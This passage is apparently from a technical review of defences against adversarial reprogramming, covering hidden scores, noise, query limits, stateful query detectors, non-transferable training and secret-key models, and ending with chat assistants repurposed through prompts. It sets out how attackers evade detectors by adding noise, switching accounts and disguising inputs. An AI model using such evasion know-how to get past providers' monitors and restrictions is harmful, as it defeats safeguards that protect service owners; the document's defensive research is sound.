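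The attack on rotated digits by Ye, Chen and Liu needed only labels, which is some evidence that reprogramming can work without scores. Its program has a single adjustable number, the angle. An attacker can find the angle by trial and error, but a frame has far too many adjustable numbers for that.

A genetic search might work even when a model returns only labels. Cerreta and Costa scored each mask on 800 faces, so an attacker could rank masks by how many labels were correct, without knowing the model's confidence. They also repurposed a digit classifier to tell A from B with 96% accuracy. They describe this classifier as returning only labels, but the search used its confidence in the digits 4 and 8, so the result doesn't show that labels are enough.

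Returning only labels may help mainly by blocking learned output layers, which largely undid the effect of adversarial training. It is therefore reasonable to combine label-only outputs with adversarial training, although the evidence for doing so comes from white-box attacks.

Hiding scores hurts honest customers more than rounding them does. Without scores, customers can't send uncertain cases to a human, choose their own threshold for blocking a picture, or see that the second most likely label was almost as likely as the first. This could be a serious loss for a medical service. Hiding scores also doesn't stop an attacker who already has a working program with a simple label mapping, because that program needs only the top label.

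### Adding noise to the answers

Adding noise to the scores hampers the estimator in the same way as the random switching in HRS, but the provider can choose how much to add. The attacker can again respond with larger steps. Averaging away noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each score takes around seven million times as many queries with the small step above, but only about eight times as many with μ = 10. At Clarifai's prices, eight times as many queries would raise the cost of the autism attack to about $184. The calculation again assumes a gradient of length 1, so only the large difference between the results for the two step sizes is informative, not the exact figures.

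The provider could keep the noise small enough to leave the top label unchanged, but this would affect neither customers who use only the label nor an attacker who has already trained a program. Noise that changes labels would harm both. Replacing 10% of Inception V3's answers with random categories would lower its accuracy on ImageNet from 78% to about 70%, and its accuracy when reprogrammed for MNIST from 98% to about 88%. If the provider adds fresh noise to every answer, repeating queries can recover the lost accuracy, as it might with HRS, but honest customers would have to pay for the extra queries too.

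### Limiting queries

Query limits work best while the attacker is still training the adversarial program. In the Microsoft experiment, 1,860 queries produced a program no better than guessing, and 5,580 produced one with 62% accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the 23,800 queries for the Clarifai moderation model would take 24 days on one account or one day on 24 accounts. A shop using one account to sort 50,000 product photographs would need 50 days.

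The genetic search is much more vulnerable to query quotas and fees. Cerreta and Costa calculate that it needs up to 26 million queries per mask, which would cost about $25,000 at the per-query price Clarifai charged for the autism attack. They expect quotas to raise the attacker's costs substantially but didn't test any.

Some attackers need far fewer queries to the provider's model. Zheng and colleagues tested an attack that trains the program on a surrogate, a similar network the attacker controls, and then only fine-tunes it on the target. Fitting an output layer takes one query per labelled image, or 930 for the autism scans, although the layer gets little information when the service returns only a few scores. Once the program works, a query limit restricts how much computing the attacker can take but doesn't stop the misuse.

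### What published guidance recommends

Microsoft has included reprogramming in its security guidance since 2019. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, list it among 11 kinds of deliberate attack. They note that the attacker needs no special privileges and sends images just as a legitimate customer would. They prescribe no technical defences, because the right defence depends on the situation.

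In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guide for engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) recommend countering reprogramming with strong authentication and access control, closing offenders' accounts, and a service-level agreement that sets how quickly the provider must fix a reported problem. They cite no tests of these measures. Their example fits reprogramming only loosely, since it involves outsiders who use a poorly protected face-recognition service to build a deepfake generator. In a separate 2019 guide to ranking security reports, they call reprogramming an "abuse/account takedown scenario".

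The engineers' guide mentions most of the interface measures, but as defences against other attacks. It recommends rounding scores to prevent model stealing, where someone builds a copy of a model from its answers, and notes that most legitimate callers don't need several decimal places. For attempts to reconstruct private training data, it recommends rate limits, input checks and minimal outputs. These measures may also work against reprogramming, but the guide offers no evidence that they do.

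*AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a primer from the telecoms company Ericsson, recommends protecting access to the model and its parameters, updating the model regularly and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. It cites no tests of these measures against reprogramming. An update could break an existing adversarial program, but the attacker could probably use the old program as a starting point for a new one.

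*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is a broader taxonomy whose keywords include abuse, data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach. According to SecurityWeek, NIST published an earlier edition with a warning that there is no foolproof way to protect AI systems.

Closing accounts is the advice most specific to reprogramming. It would stop a finished program as well as one the attacker is still training, but the provider first has to work out which accounts to close.

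## Can a provider catch the attacker by comparing queries?

To close the right accounts, a provider needs some sign that a customer is reprogramming the model. A black-box attacker produces such a sign while learning the program, because each gradient estimate takes q + 1 queries that show the same image with tiny changes. The provider therefore receives long runs of nearly identical images.

A stateful detector looks for such runs by storing a user's past queries and raising an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed one against misclassification attacks. Zheng and colleagues applied it to reprogramming in a 2022 preprint and an expanded 2023 journal article. They describe it as the first defence against reprogramming by black-box attackers.

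### How the detector works

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixel values. The detector therefore uses an encoder, a small convolutional network that turns each image into 256 numbers. For every query, it

1. encodes the new image,
2. finds the k = 50 stored queries whose codes are nearest and averages their distances from the new one,
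3. raises an alarm if this average is below a threshold ρ.

After an alarm, the provider blocks the account and the detector clears its store.

Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. If D is the distance between the two codes, the loss for a pair is

- ½D² if both photographs belong to the same category
- ½ max(0, 1 − D)² if they belong to different categories

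At a distance D of 0.4, two photographs of beagles have a loss of 0.08, so training pulls them closer together. A photograph of a beagle and one of a ship have a loss of 0.18, and training pushes them apart until D reaches 1.

The encoder isn't very accurate: it classified 62.6% of pairs correctly for images 224 pixels across and 64.0% for images 299 pixels across, where guessing would give 50% if half the pairs matched. The low accuracy may not matter for spotting near-copies, but the choice of training pairs could affect honest customers. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image, while this one was trained to group different photographs of the same kind of thing. A shop that sends only pictures of shoes might therefore look more suspicious with this encoder than with theirs.

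To set the threshold ρ, both groups ran ordinary images through the detector in random order and chose the value at which 0.1% of them would raise an alarm. A higher ρ flags more attackers but also falsely flags more honest customers. The journal article states the opposite in one place, which contradicts the detector's rule. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50 because, at a fixed rate of false alarms, the threshold could rise steeply until k reached about 50 and only slowly after that. A larger k would also give the attacker more queries before the first possible alarm.

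A false alarm rate of 0.1% per query is high if one alarm closes an account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. A customer who sent that many equally varied photographs would raise about 50 alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Zheng and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for other honest traffic, such as product photographs or frames from a security camera.

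### Reprogramming a monitored network

The detector can't judge a query until it has stored 50 others, and it starts again after every alarm. It can therefore raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. Zheng and colleagues measure its success by

σ* = D(k + 1)/Q

where D now stands for the number of alarms and Q for the number of queries. A value of 100% means that the detector caught every account at the first opportunity.

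In one experiment, the attacker reprograms ResNet 50 to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Each 200 × 200 pixel picture sits inside a 224 × 224 image, which leaves a frame 12 pixels wide for the program. Six ImageNet categories stand for each type of lesion. The attacker makes ten passes through 7,800 labelled pictures and uses q = 65 random directions for each gradient estimate.

The reprogrammed network classified 79.11% of 780 test pictures correctly, compared with 80.92% for an attacker who knew the weights. The 51,480 counted queries raised 973 alarms, so

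σ* = 973 × 51/51,480 = 96.39%

The attacker would get about 53 queries out of each account and need nearly a thousand accounts. The experiment assumes that the attacker opens a new account after every alarm, so the alarms make the program harder to learn but not less accurate. The detector doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it affects honest customers only when it raises a false alarm.

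The next table gives results for ResNet 50 on skin lesions and on retinopathy, the eye disease caused by diabetes. In the rows marked "surrogate", the attacker prepared the program on AlexNet, then fine-tuned it by querying ResNet 50.

| Attacker's task | Method | Reprogramming accuracy | Counted queries | Alarms | σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Queries only, q = 65 | 79.11% | 51,480 | 973 | 96.39% |
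| Skin lesions | Surrogate, q = 10 | 80.43% | 8,580 | 144 | 85.59% |
| Skin lesions | Surrogate, q = 5 | 75.86% | 4,680 | 73 | 79.55% |
| Retinopathy | Queries only, q = 55 | 78.17% | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.89% |
| Retinopathy | Surrogate, q = 10 | 82.21% | 26,400 | 461 | 89.06% |
| Retinopathy | Surrogate, q = 5 | 77.64% | 14,400 | 193 | 68.35% |

The detector did about as well when the roles were reversed and AlexNet was the target.

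### How many queries did the attack really take?

The query totals don't match the attack that Zheng and colleagues describe. Every total in the table equals the number of test images times q + 1. For the skin lesions, 780 × 66 = 51,480. But the attacker learns the program from the training images, and ten passes through 7,800 of them would take

10 × 7,800 × 66 = 5,148,000 queries

which is exactly 100 times the reported number. For retinopathy, with 3,000 training images and 2,400 test images, the same calculation gives 1,680,000 queries, or 12.5 times the reported number. The journal article repeats the totals from the preprint without explaining them.

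Perhaps Zheng and colleagues ran the detector on one pass through the test images as a sample of the attack. If so, σ* may still be a fair estimate of how often the detector catches an account, but the attacker would need far more accounts than the table suggests. At the same rate of alarms, learning the skin-lesion program from scratch would take about 97,000 accounts instead of 973, and fine-tuning it with q = 10 about 14,400 instead of 144. The attack would also be fairly expensive without any detector. At the price Clarifai charged Tsai and colleagues, five million queries cost about $5,000, while 51,480 cost about $50.

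The number of alarms per query is therefore more reliable than the total number of alarms. The reduction from using a surrogate is also fairly reliable, because the same counting method applies to both attacks on each task.

### Preparing the program on another model

An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute exact gradients on it without sending the provider anything. The program may then need little further adjustment to work on the target model. On skin-lesion pictures, using a surrogate cut both the counted queries and the alarms by more than 80%. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with queries alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 780 test pictures.

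Zheng and colleagues conclude that the detector remains effective in this case because it still raised at least 73 alarms. Whether having 73 accounts blocked would deter an attacker depends on the price of an account. They don't report how accurate the surrogate's program was on the target before any fine-tuning. If it was already accurate, the attacker could have skipped the queries that caused these alarms.

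The surrogate in this experiment was unusually good because both networks were trained on ImageNet, and the journal article acknowledges that this favours the attacker. A model trained on private data would be harder to imitate, so the attacker would probably save fewer queries.

It is also unclear why an attacker with such a good surrogate would use the provider's model. In the skin-lesion experiment, the attacker had reprogrammed AlexNet with 80.78% accuracy before sending any queries. Fine-tuning the program for ResNet 50 took 144 accounts and gave 80.43%. In the retinopathy experiment, fine-tuning with 461 accounts raised accuracy from 80.33% to 82.21%. The attacker could have kept using AlexNet and lost at most about two percentage points.

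If the provider's weights are public, the attacker doesn't need a surrogate or any queries to develop the attack. Chen and colleagues state that their detector cannot detect attacks prepared offline and is not effective once the attacker has the weights. In their setting, an attacker with the weights can prepare a misleading image offline and submit it once. A reprogramming attacker who wants the provider's computing power still has to submit every new image, and the detector could flag the attack at any of these submissions.

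### Would the detector notice a finished program?

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector only on queries made while the attacker was learning a program. Once the program is finished, the attacker sends one query per image, so the series of nearly identical queries disappears. But all the queries still share the same frame, and the attacker's images may also resemble each other.

The detector would probably rate many queries from a finished program as similar, since it evidently rated framed pictures of different patients that way in the surrogate experiments. With q = 5, only six queries in those experiments show the same picture, so at least 45 of the 50 nearest stored queries must show different lesions or retinas. The detector still raised an alarm every 60 to 75 queries on average. If it raised alarms as often for a finished program as in the skin-lesion experiment with q = 5, classifying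 10,000 new lesions would take about 156 accounts.

The frame covers only 20% of the image in these experiments. In the original MNIST attack it covers over 99%, which should make the queries look even more alike. A program hidden in varied photographs might be harder to catch, but nobody has tested this.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who fits only an output layer, because their queries look to the detector like those of someone using a finished program. An attacker with 930 brain scans might lose about a dozen accounts while fitting the layer, if the detector raised alarms as often as it did for lesions and retinas.

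If the detector catches finished programs, it may also catch many honest customers. For example, a factory that photographs every circuit board from the same angle also sends pictures with a constant background and small differences. The detector has no information about how customers use the answers, so it can't distinguish the factory from an attacker by similarity alone.

### Disguised queries and limited storage

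Zheng and colleagues name two main limitations in the preprint. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, and they assumed unlimited storage. The journal article addresses the first limitation with a test in which the attacker adds random noise to every query.

This attacker failed to avoid detection while keeping useful accuracy. Even the lightest noise, with a variance of 0.001 on pixel values from −1 to 1, lowered reprogramming accuracy from 78–79% to 18–23%, and the detector still raised 47% to 80% of the possible alarms. With a variance of 2, it raised 11% or fewer, but accuracy fell to 9–11%, below the 14% expected from uniform guessing among the seven types of lesion and the 20% expected for the five grades of retinopathy.

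The attacker in this test was weak, though. Its gradient estimator took steps of length 0.1, and it disguised its queries with noise of variance 0.001. Over a whole image, the total length of that noise is more than 100 times that of the step, so the noise ruined the attacker's own measurements. We can therefore learn little from the test about attackers who disguise their queries more carefully.

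The defence assumes unlimited storage, but the codes take up little space. Chen and colleagues calculate that a customer querying Google's image service at the maximum allowed rate for 100 hours would send 10.8 million queries. The codes for those queries would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month to store. Keeping codes instead of pictures also reduces the risk to customers' privacy. Searching the stored codes for every new query is a bigger burden than storing them.

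If a provider keeps only recent queries, patient attackers can avoid alarms by paying for many extra queries. Zheng and colleagues estimate that with a store of 10,000 queries, this would cost about $1,000 at Google's prices, even for the attack that raised only 73 alarms. The same calculation gives about $14,600 for the attack that raised 973 alarms.

### What an account costs

Blocking an attacker's account helps more when it is hard to open another. Chen and colleagues assume there is some practical obstacle, such as having to provide a valid credit card or phone number or pay a fee. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, assume that the attacker can switch accounts with almost no effort or expense.

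If each account costs the attacker $1, the 973 alarms add $973 to the roughly $50 that 51,480 queries would cost at Clarifai's price, making the attack about 20 times as expensive. At one cent per account, they add less than $10. With the surrogate and q = 10, the accounts would cost $144 at the higher price and $1.44 at the lower. The detector would therefore do little for a provider that lets anyone register with an email address, but it could help a lot if the provider checks customers' identities.

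Detectors for model stealing have the same problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) cites a detector called SEAT that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) describes a defence against people who try to copy an encoder through its public interface. It makes the answers less useful to users who explore an unusually large part of the encoder's range. It also transforms each user's answers differently, to stop an attacker from simply combining answers from several accounts. Similar transformations might hamper a reprogramming attacker who keeps changing accounts, but they would be harder to apply to a classifier, because customers need to know which score belongs to which category. An attacker who reprograms a model for one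 narrow task also might not explore enough of the range to receive less useful answers.

### How later detectors have fared

Later research on stateful detectors concerns misclassification attacks, so it applies only indirectly to reprogramming. The original detector did reasonably well in its inventors' tests. On CIFAR-10, two standard attacks triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms for each misleading image they produced. Among the adaptive attacks that succeeded more than half the time, the one that triggered the fewest alarms still triggered 97 per image.

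*Blacklight* (2020) criticises that detector for flagging only a small share of an attack's queries, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts. The detector clears its store after every alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51. Blacklight's own detector compares each query with earlier queries from all users, so opening new accounts doesn't hide the similarity. For a provider worried about reprogramming, the defence would then no longer depend on the price of an account.

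Blacklight soon proved vulnerable to an adaptive attack from 2023. In tests by Li and colleagues, the attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against another detector, PIHA. Their own detector examines how a whole series of queries is connected, instead of comparing each query only with its nearest match. It reduced the success rate to 4.08%, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. But other researchers had designed that attack for earlier detectors, so a new attack might do better, as happened with SAP.

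Lowering the false alarm rate makes any such detector less sensitive. Hooda and colleagues illustrate this with a simple detector that rounds every value in an image to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if two rounded images match. Suppose the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to an image. If the image has just one value, the detection rate is at most

1 − p(1 − a)

where a is the false alarm rate and p is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. For β = 0.5, p is about 32%. The limit is then 68.3% if the provider accepts 0.1% false alarms and 71.4% if it accepts 10%. The published formula for images with many values uses the wrong probability, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. Their experiments are more informative. With both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, on two large collections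 of photographs.

The newest detector, presented in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), uses the model's scores to ease this conflict. It first looks for similar queries, then checks whether their scores are related over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to show a trend. Frames from a security camera may look just as similar, but their scores should vary independently.

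They tested this on a mixture of attack queries, ordinary photographs and camera frames. These are the averages over five misclassification attacks on ImageNet:

| Detector | Attack queries caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

A false alarm rate of 6% would still be far too high for a service that closes accounts. It is also hard to compare with the 0.1% in the reprogramming experiments, because Lee and colleagues define the rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The test was also deliberately difficult, with camera frames making up 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless images, so the rate would be lower on ordinary traffic.

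The check on scores might help a provider catch someone learning an adversarial program, because the program changes in response to the answers. However, the attacker switches between many images, which could hide the trend in the scores. Lee and colleagues didn't test the check on reprogramming. A finished program would probably pass, because its user sends unrelated images and doesn't adapt them to earlier answers, so the scores should vary as independently as those for harmless camera frames.

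## Can a model be trained to be useless for other tasks?

Filters and detectors leave the network unchanged, but an owner could instead train it to do badly at everything except its original task. That would also work against finished adversarial programs, and might protect a model whose weights are public. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against an adversarial program or a visual prompt. The available tests are against attackers who retrain the weights, replace the output layer or disguise their images.

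### Non-transferable learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train a network on permitted and forbidden data together. In simplified form, the training minimises

L_permitted − min(1, 0.1 × L_forbidden × D)

The two L terms are the network's average losses on permitted and forbidden data. D measures how much the network's features, the numbers its inner layers pass to the output layer, differ between permitted and forbidden images. Training therefore rewards accuracy on permitted data, errors on forbidden data, and different features for the two. The limit of 1 keeps the forbidden data from dominating the training. Without D, training might change only the last layers, and an attacker could easily restore the lost accuracy by retraining them.

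If the owner can't name the forbidden data, a second network generates altered versions of the permitted images, and the training treats these as forbidden. The table shows results for both methods on a network that classifies MNIST-M, a set of MNIST digits on varied backgrounds. In the column for named data, each forbidden set had its own network.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Forbidden data named | Forbidden data generated |
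|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M (permitted) | 91.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| MNIST | 97.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| Digits from envelopes | 80.0% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| House numbers | 47.8% | 19.1% | 7.8% |
| Synthetic digits | 45.5% | 10.2% | 20.1% |

The method works well in this test, but the test uses only images of digits. The network fails at its original task when the digits look different, whereas a reprogramming attacker wants it to do a different task. Wang and colleagues leave restricting a model to certain tasks for future work.

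They also trained networks to work only when the image carries a faint authorised patch. With the patch, the MNIST-M version classified 90.6% of permitted digits correctly. On forbidden MNIST digits, its accuracy was 9.5% without the patch and 42.7% with it. Like an adversarial program, the patch is a constant change to the input, and it restored some of the suppressed accuracy even though nobody had optimised it for MNIST. For every other combination of network and forbidden digits, the patch added less than ten percentage points. An adversarial program optimised for the forbidden digits might do better, but they didn't try one.

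### Wrong answers can still be useful

A reprogramming attacker chooses the label mapping, so low accuracy on forbidden data doesn't prove that the network's answers are useless. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey and benchmark (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), describes one method that trains the network to give forbidden images the next label in order. If the network labels every 3 as a 4, the attacker only has to read each "4" as a 3.

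If a network gives nearly the same answer to every forbidden image, an attacker can recover much less by remapping its labels. Low accuracy could result from either this behaviour or consistent errors that remapping would correct, so a test of reprogramming would have to let the attacker fit a mapping.

### Training that resists fine-tuning

Non-transferable learning was not designed for an attacker who retrains the network on forbidden data. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, try to stop this by simulating the attack during training:

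1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on forbidden data for up to 50 steps.
2. They adjust the original model so that its fine-tuned copies do worse.
3. They train it on its original task again to repair the damage.

Training repeats this cycle 800 times, varying the learning rate and the number of images per step. The second stage can use either of two losses. One penalises the right label and blocks a single task, so an owner could suppress the model's ability to guess race from faces but still allow gender recognition. The other pushes the network towards giving every answer equal probability, which blocks all classification of the forbidden images and should also leave less information for a label mapping.

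In the main experiment, the model's original task was to sort images into ten easy ImageNet categories, and the forbidden task was CIFAR-10. An attacker who trained a network from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy on the forbidden task.

| Model | Original task | CIFAR-10, all weights fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, only a new output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 56.2% |
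| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% |

SOPHON thus left the attacker worse off than training from scratch would have. But attackers who trained for longer with either of two other optimisers reached 75.6% and 78.8%. Deng and colleagues put these results 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, with about ten times the effort.

Reprogramming leaves the weights alone, so it may seem easier to resist than fine-tuning. In one sense it is. If the first layer computes Wx + b, adding a program p to the image gives

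W(x + p) + b = Wx + (Wp + b)

which is the same as changing the constants b. (In a convolutional layer, the matching constants would have to vary with position.) A model that resisted every possible change to its weights would therefore resist such programs as well. But SOPHON only makes certain training procedures fail. It never simulates a search over inputs, and such a search may not run into the same obstacles.

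Related methods for image generators show how narrow this kind of protection can be. *IMMA* (2023) trains a text-to-image model to be a poor starting point for harmful fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it and three similar methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026). When the attacker imitated five artists' styles using the expected learning rate, IMMA lowered the attacker's result by 18% to 24%. With a learning rate ten times higher, it lowered the result by only 1% to 5%. For MIMA, which protects several styles at once, the same change took the average reduction from 21% to −5%, meaning the protected model was slightly easier to misuse than the unprotected one.

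These attackers still changed the weights. If they can defeat the protection just by using a different learning rate, it seems unwise to rely on that protection against attackers who leave the weights alone and learn a program instead.

### Attackers who leave the network frozen

The attack in the last column of the SOPHON table is closer to reprogramming, because the attacker freezes the network and trains only a new output layer. The attacker did better on the model protected by non-transferable learning than on the unprotected one. Hong and colleagues found stronger protection when they benchmarked five methods, including non-transferable learning and SOPHON, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Attackers who trained a new output layer reached only 10% to 17% accuracy. The networks and datasets differ, and Hong and colleagues gave the attacker only 10% of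 the training data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

In both studies, the output layer used the network's inner features. Customers usually receive only the final scores, ten for these models, so they would have less information to work with. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024) addresses services that do return features. It argues that non-transferable learning doesn't apply to such services and proposes a separate method, EncoderLock.

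Changes to the input can also weaken protection while the network stays frozen. Li and colleagues attacked two protected image classifiers by training a new output layer on slightly altered images. On a flower-recognition task, the first protection method lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 71.2%, and altering the images raised it to 75.9%. The second method lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 33.5%, and altering the images raised it to 39.3%. Random noise of the same size didn't help. The attacker knew the weights. Each training image was altered separately, so this still wasn't a test of a single program for all inputs.

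The first of these methods comes from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025). It makes the features for the forbidden task vary greatly in some directions and very little in others, which slows down gradient-based training. This may not hinder an attacker who computes the output layer directly, as in *You Only Reprogram Once*, because that calculation uses no gradient steps and its Σ⁻¹ term compensates for uneven variation. The attack would work only if the small variations remained measurable, and nobody has tried it on a model immunized this way.

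*Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of a black-box attack. The attacker, who can't change the model and sees only its raw scores, trains a separate network to make forbidden images resemble permitted ones while preserving what they show. This training uses gradients estimated by querying the model for scores. With 1% of the permitted data, the attack raised accuracy on forbidden images by up to 55.7 points. Its accuracy was up to 34.2 points higher than that of earlier attacks that changed the model's weights.

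So a non-transferable model can fail even when the attacker controls only the input. Xiang and colleagues' disguise differs from an adversarial program because it changes each image differently and the attacker still wants the model's original classes. A constant frame is less flexible than a disguising network, but a reprogramming attacker has labelled examples and can choose the label mapping. Xiang and colleagues' attacker used neither on the forbidden data.

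### Models that need a secret key

Some models work properly only with a secret key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) describes a design in which the owner trains the model on images transformed with the key, for instance by shuffling pixels within small blocks. Authorised users apply the same transformation to their queries. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) reports that, in tests on the CIFAR and ImageNet datasets, accuracy dropped sharply for users who had the wrong key or sent plain images.

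These tests measure only performance on the original task. A reprogramming attacker probably doesn't need the key, because a locked model is still an ordinary network that has learned to classify strange-looking images. The attacker's images don't have to resemble the training data, so the attacker can learn a program for the locked model directly. Authorised customers already have the key, and it doesn't limit what they do with the model.

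The key can also be a small set of weights, as in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025). The model is unusable for its original task without the correct values for these weights. This could hinder someone who steals the locked file to reprogram it, but not a customer who queries the unlocked model through a service.

### The original task needs the same features

All these methods face the problem that features useful for one task are often useful for others. A network that recognises dogs and ships has to respond to edges, textures and shapes, which also help in classifying flowers or skin lesions. That is probably why an output layer alone did so well on CIFAR-10. Even removing everything the network has learned wouldn't be enough, since attackers can reprogram untrained networks for easy tasks.

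*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* makes this limit more precise for linear models. Whether protection is possible depends on the angle between the main directions in which the original data and the forbidden data vary. If the angle is large, the owner can distort the features for the forbidden task with little effect on the original one. If both datasets vary in exactly the same way, any distortion affects both equally.

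The attacks in Hong and colleagues' benchmark also suggest that training often hides an ability without removing it. The table gives the highest accuracy each type of attack achieved on forbidden data. An unprotected network scored 65.7%.

| Protection | Before the attack | Retrained on permitted data | Retrained on labelled forbidden data | Retrained on unlabelled forbidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
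| Non-transferable learning | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

The attackers in the permitted-data column never used a forbidden image, so they can't have taught the network what such images look like. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by training it to give consistent answers on slightly altered permitted images. The necessary features must have been there already or have been easy to rebuild from the original task. These attackers changed the network's weights, which an adversarial program can't do, so a program might recover less accuracy.

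The owner also can't list every task an attacker might choose. Generating forbidden data helps only if the generated images resemble what the attacker will send. Altered digits may represent other digits fairly well, but not brain scans inside a frame. The protection can also reduce accuracy on the original task when that task is difficult. On DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, drawings and other pictures, an ordinary network classified 45.6% of permitted images correctly, compared with 7.6% for one trained with non-transferable learning.

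### Blocking only a few tasks

A provider may need to block only the few uses that would cause real harm, such as sorting faces by ethnicity, and could ignore harmless ones, such as reading digits with a photo classifier. SOPHON suits this approach. Deng and colleagues used it to protect models against five named datasets, one at a time. Under their standard attack, fine-tuning reached only 9% to 20% accuracy on those datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed between 96% and 98%.

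The owner needs example images from each forbidden task, and the protection applies to those images as they normally look. A reprogramming attacker can shrink them, put them in a frame or scramble their pixels. The owner could include some of these changes in the training, but there are far too many possible arrangements to cover.

Scrambling hardly mattered for MNIST, but it may hinder the attacker more on difficult tasks. An attacker trying to infer something subtle from a face probably needs the features the network computes from a recognisable face. If so, naming forbidden tasks would protect best where the target model gives the attacker a real advantage over a simple network trained from scratch.

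## Do defences hold when a language model is repurposed by a prompt?

A shop can easily name the task it wants its customer assistant to do, but the general language model behind the assistant can do thousands of others. A customer who asks the assistant for Python code repurposes a fixed model through its input, as an adversarial program does.

### From learned programs to written prompts

Reprogramming reached text in 2018, the year of the original image attack. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, couldn't put a frame of adjustable numbers around a sentence, because text consists of separate words or characters. Their program instead replaces every token (a word or character) of the attacker's text with a word the target model knows. To choose the word for position i, it adds up scores from a table θ:

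hᵢ = sum over j = 0, …, k − 1 of θ[j, token at position i + ⌊k/2⌋ − j]

Each entry θ[j, t] is a list of scores, one for each word in the target model's vocabulary. The program converts the totals in hᵢ into probabilities and draws a word. With k = 5, the choice depends on the token itself and the two tokens on each side. Repurposing a question classifier to sort surnames by origin takes 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 adjustable numbers, since there are 66 characters and 1,205 words. In one case the program turned "Murphy" into a string containing "world", "city" and "university", because the category for questions about places stood for Scottish names.

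The black-box attacker saw only the target model's top label, not its scores. The attack gave the program +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and made rewarded word choices more likely. On surnames it reached 81% to 94% accuracy, compared with 97% to nearly 100% for an attacker who knew the weights. On question types it reached 95% with one target model but only 69% and 71% with the other two. So hiding the scores doesn't reliably stop even a program with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, at least for text. The attacker did need to know the target model's vocabulary. Neekhara and colleagues called for research on defences but didn't test any.

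In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues describe reprogramming and prompting with one formula:

new model(x) = O(f(I(x)))

Here f is the fixed model, I changes the input as the program does in adversarial reprogramming, and O interprets the output as the label mapping does. In prompt tuning, training finds vectors to insert among the model's internal representations of words. In what the survey calls prompt instruction, a person writes I in ordinary language, and O often does nothing because the model's reply is already the answer.

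Customers of a chat service can't use prompt tuning because it requires access to the model's internals, but they can repurpose the model by typing a prompt. With a written prompt, there is also no label mapping for the provider to disrupt.

Developers build language models to follow new instructions, so a model that does so is working as intended. The owner therefore has to define which tasks are permitted, usually in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) calls a request off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. This definition still leaves borderline cases. A grocery assistant should probably convert cups to grams for a recipe, but perhaps not for a chemistry assignment.

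### How often does this happen?

Some of the best-known examples are doubtful. Viral posts claimed that McDonald's assistant would debug Python code, but an unnamed source in Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* says an internal investigation found no evidence of this. Chipotle called a similar post about its bot, Pepper, "Photoshopped" and said Pepper couldn't write code. That conflicts with InternetUA's *Спеціально для програмістів. Розробник перетворив чат-бота Chipotle на безкоштовного ШІ-помічника* (2026), which relays a Gizmodo report and describes two developers who used Pepper for programming until Chipotle changed the service.

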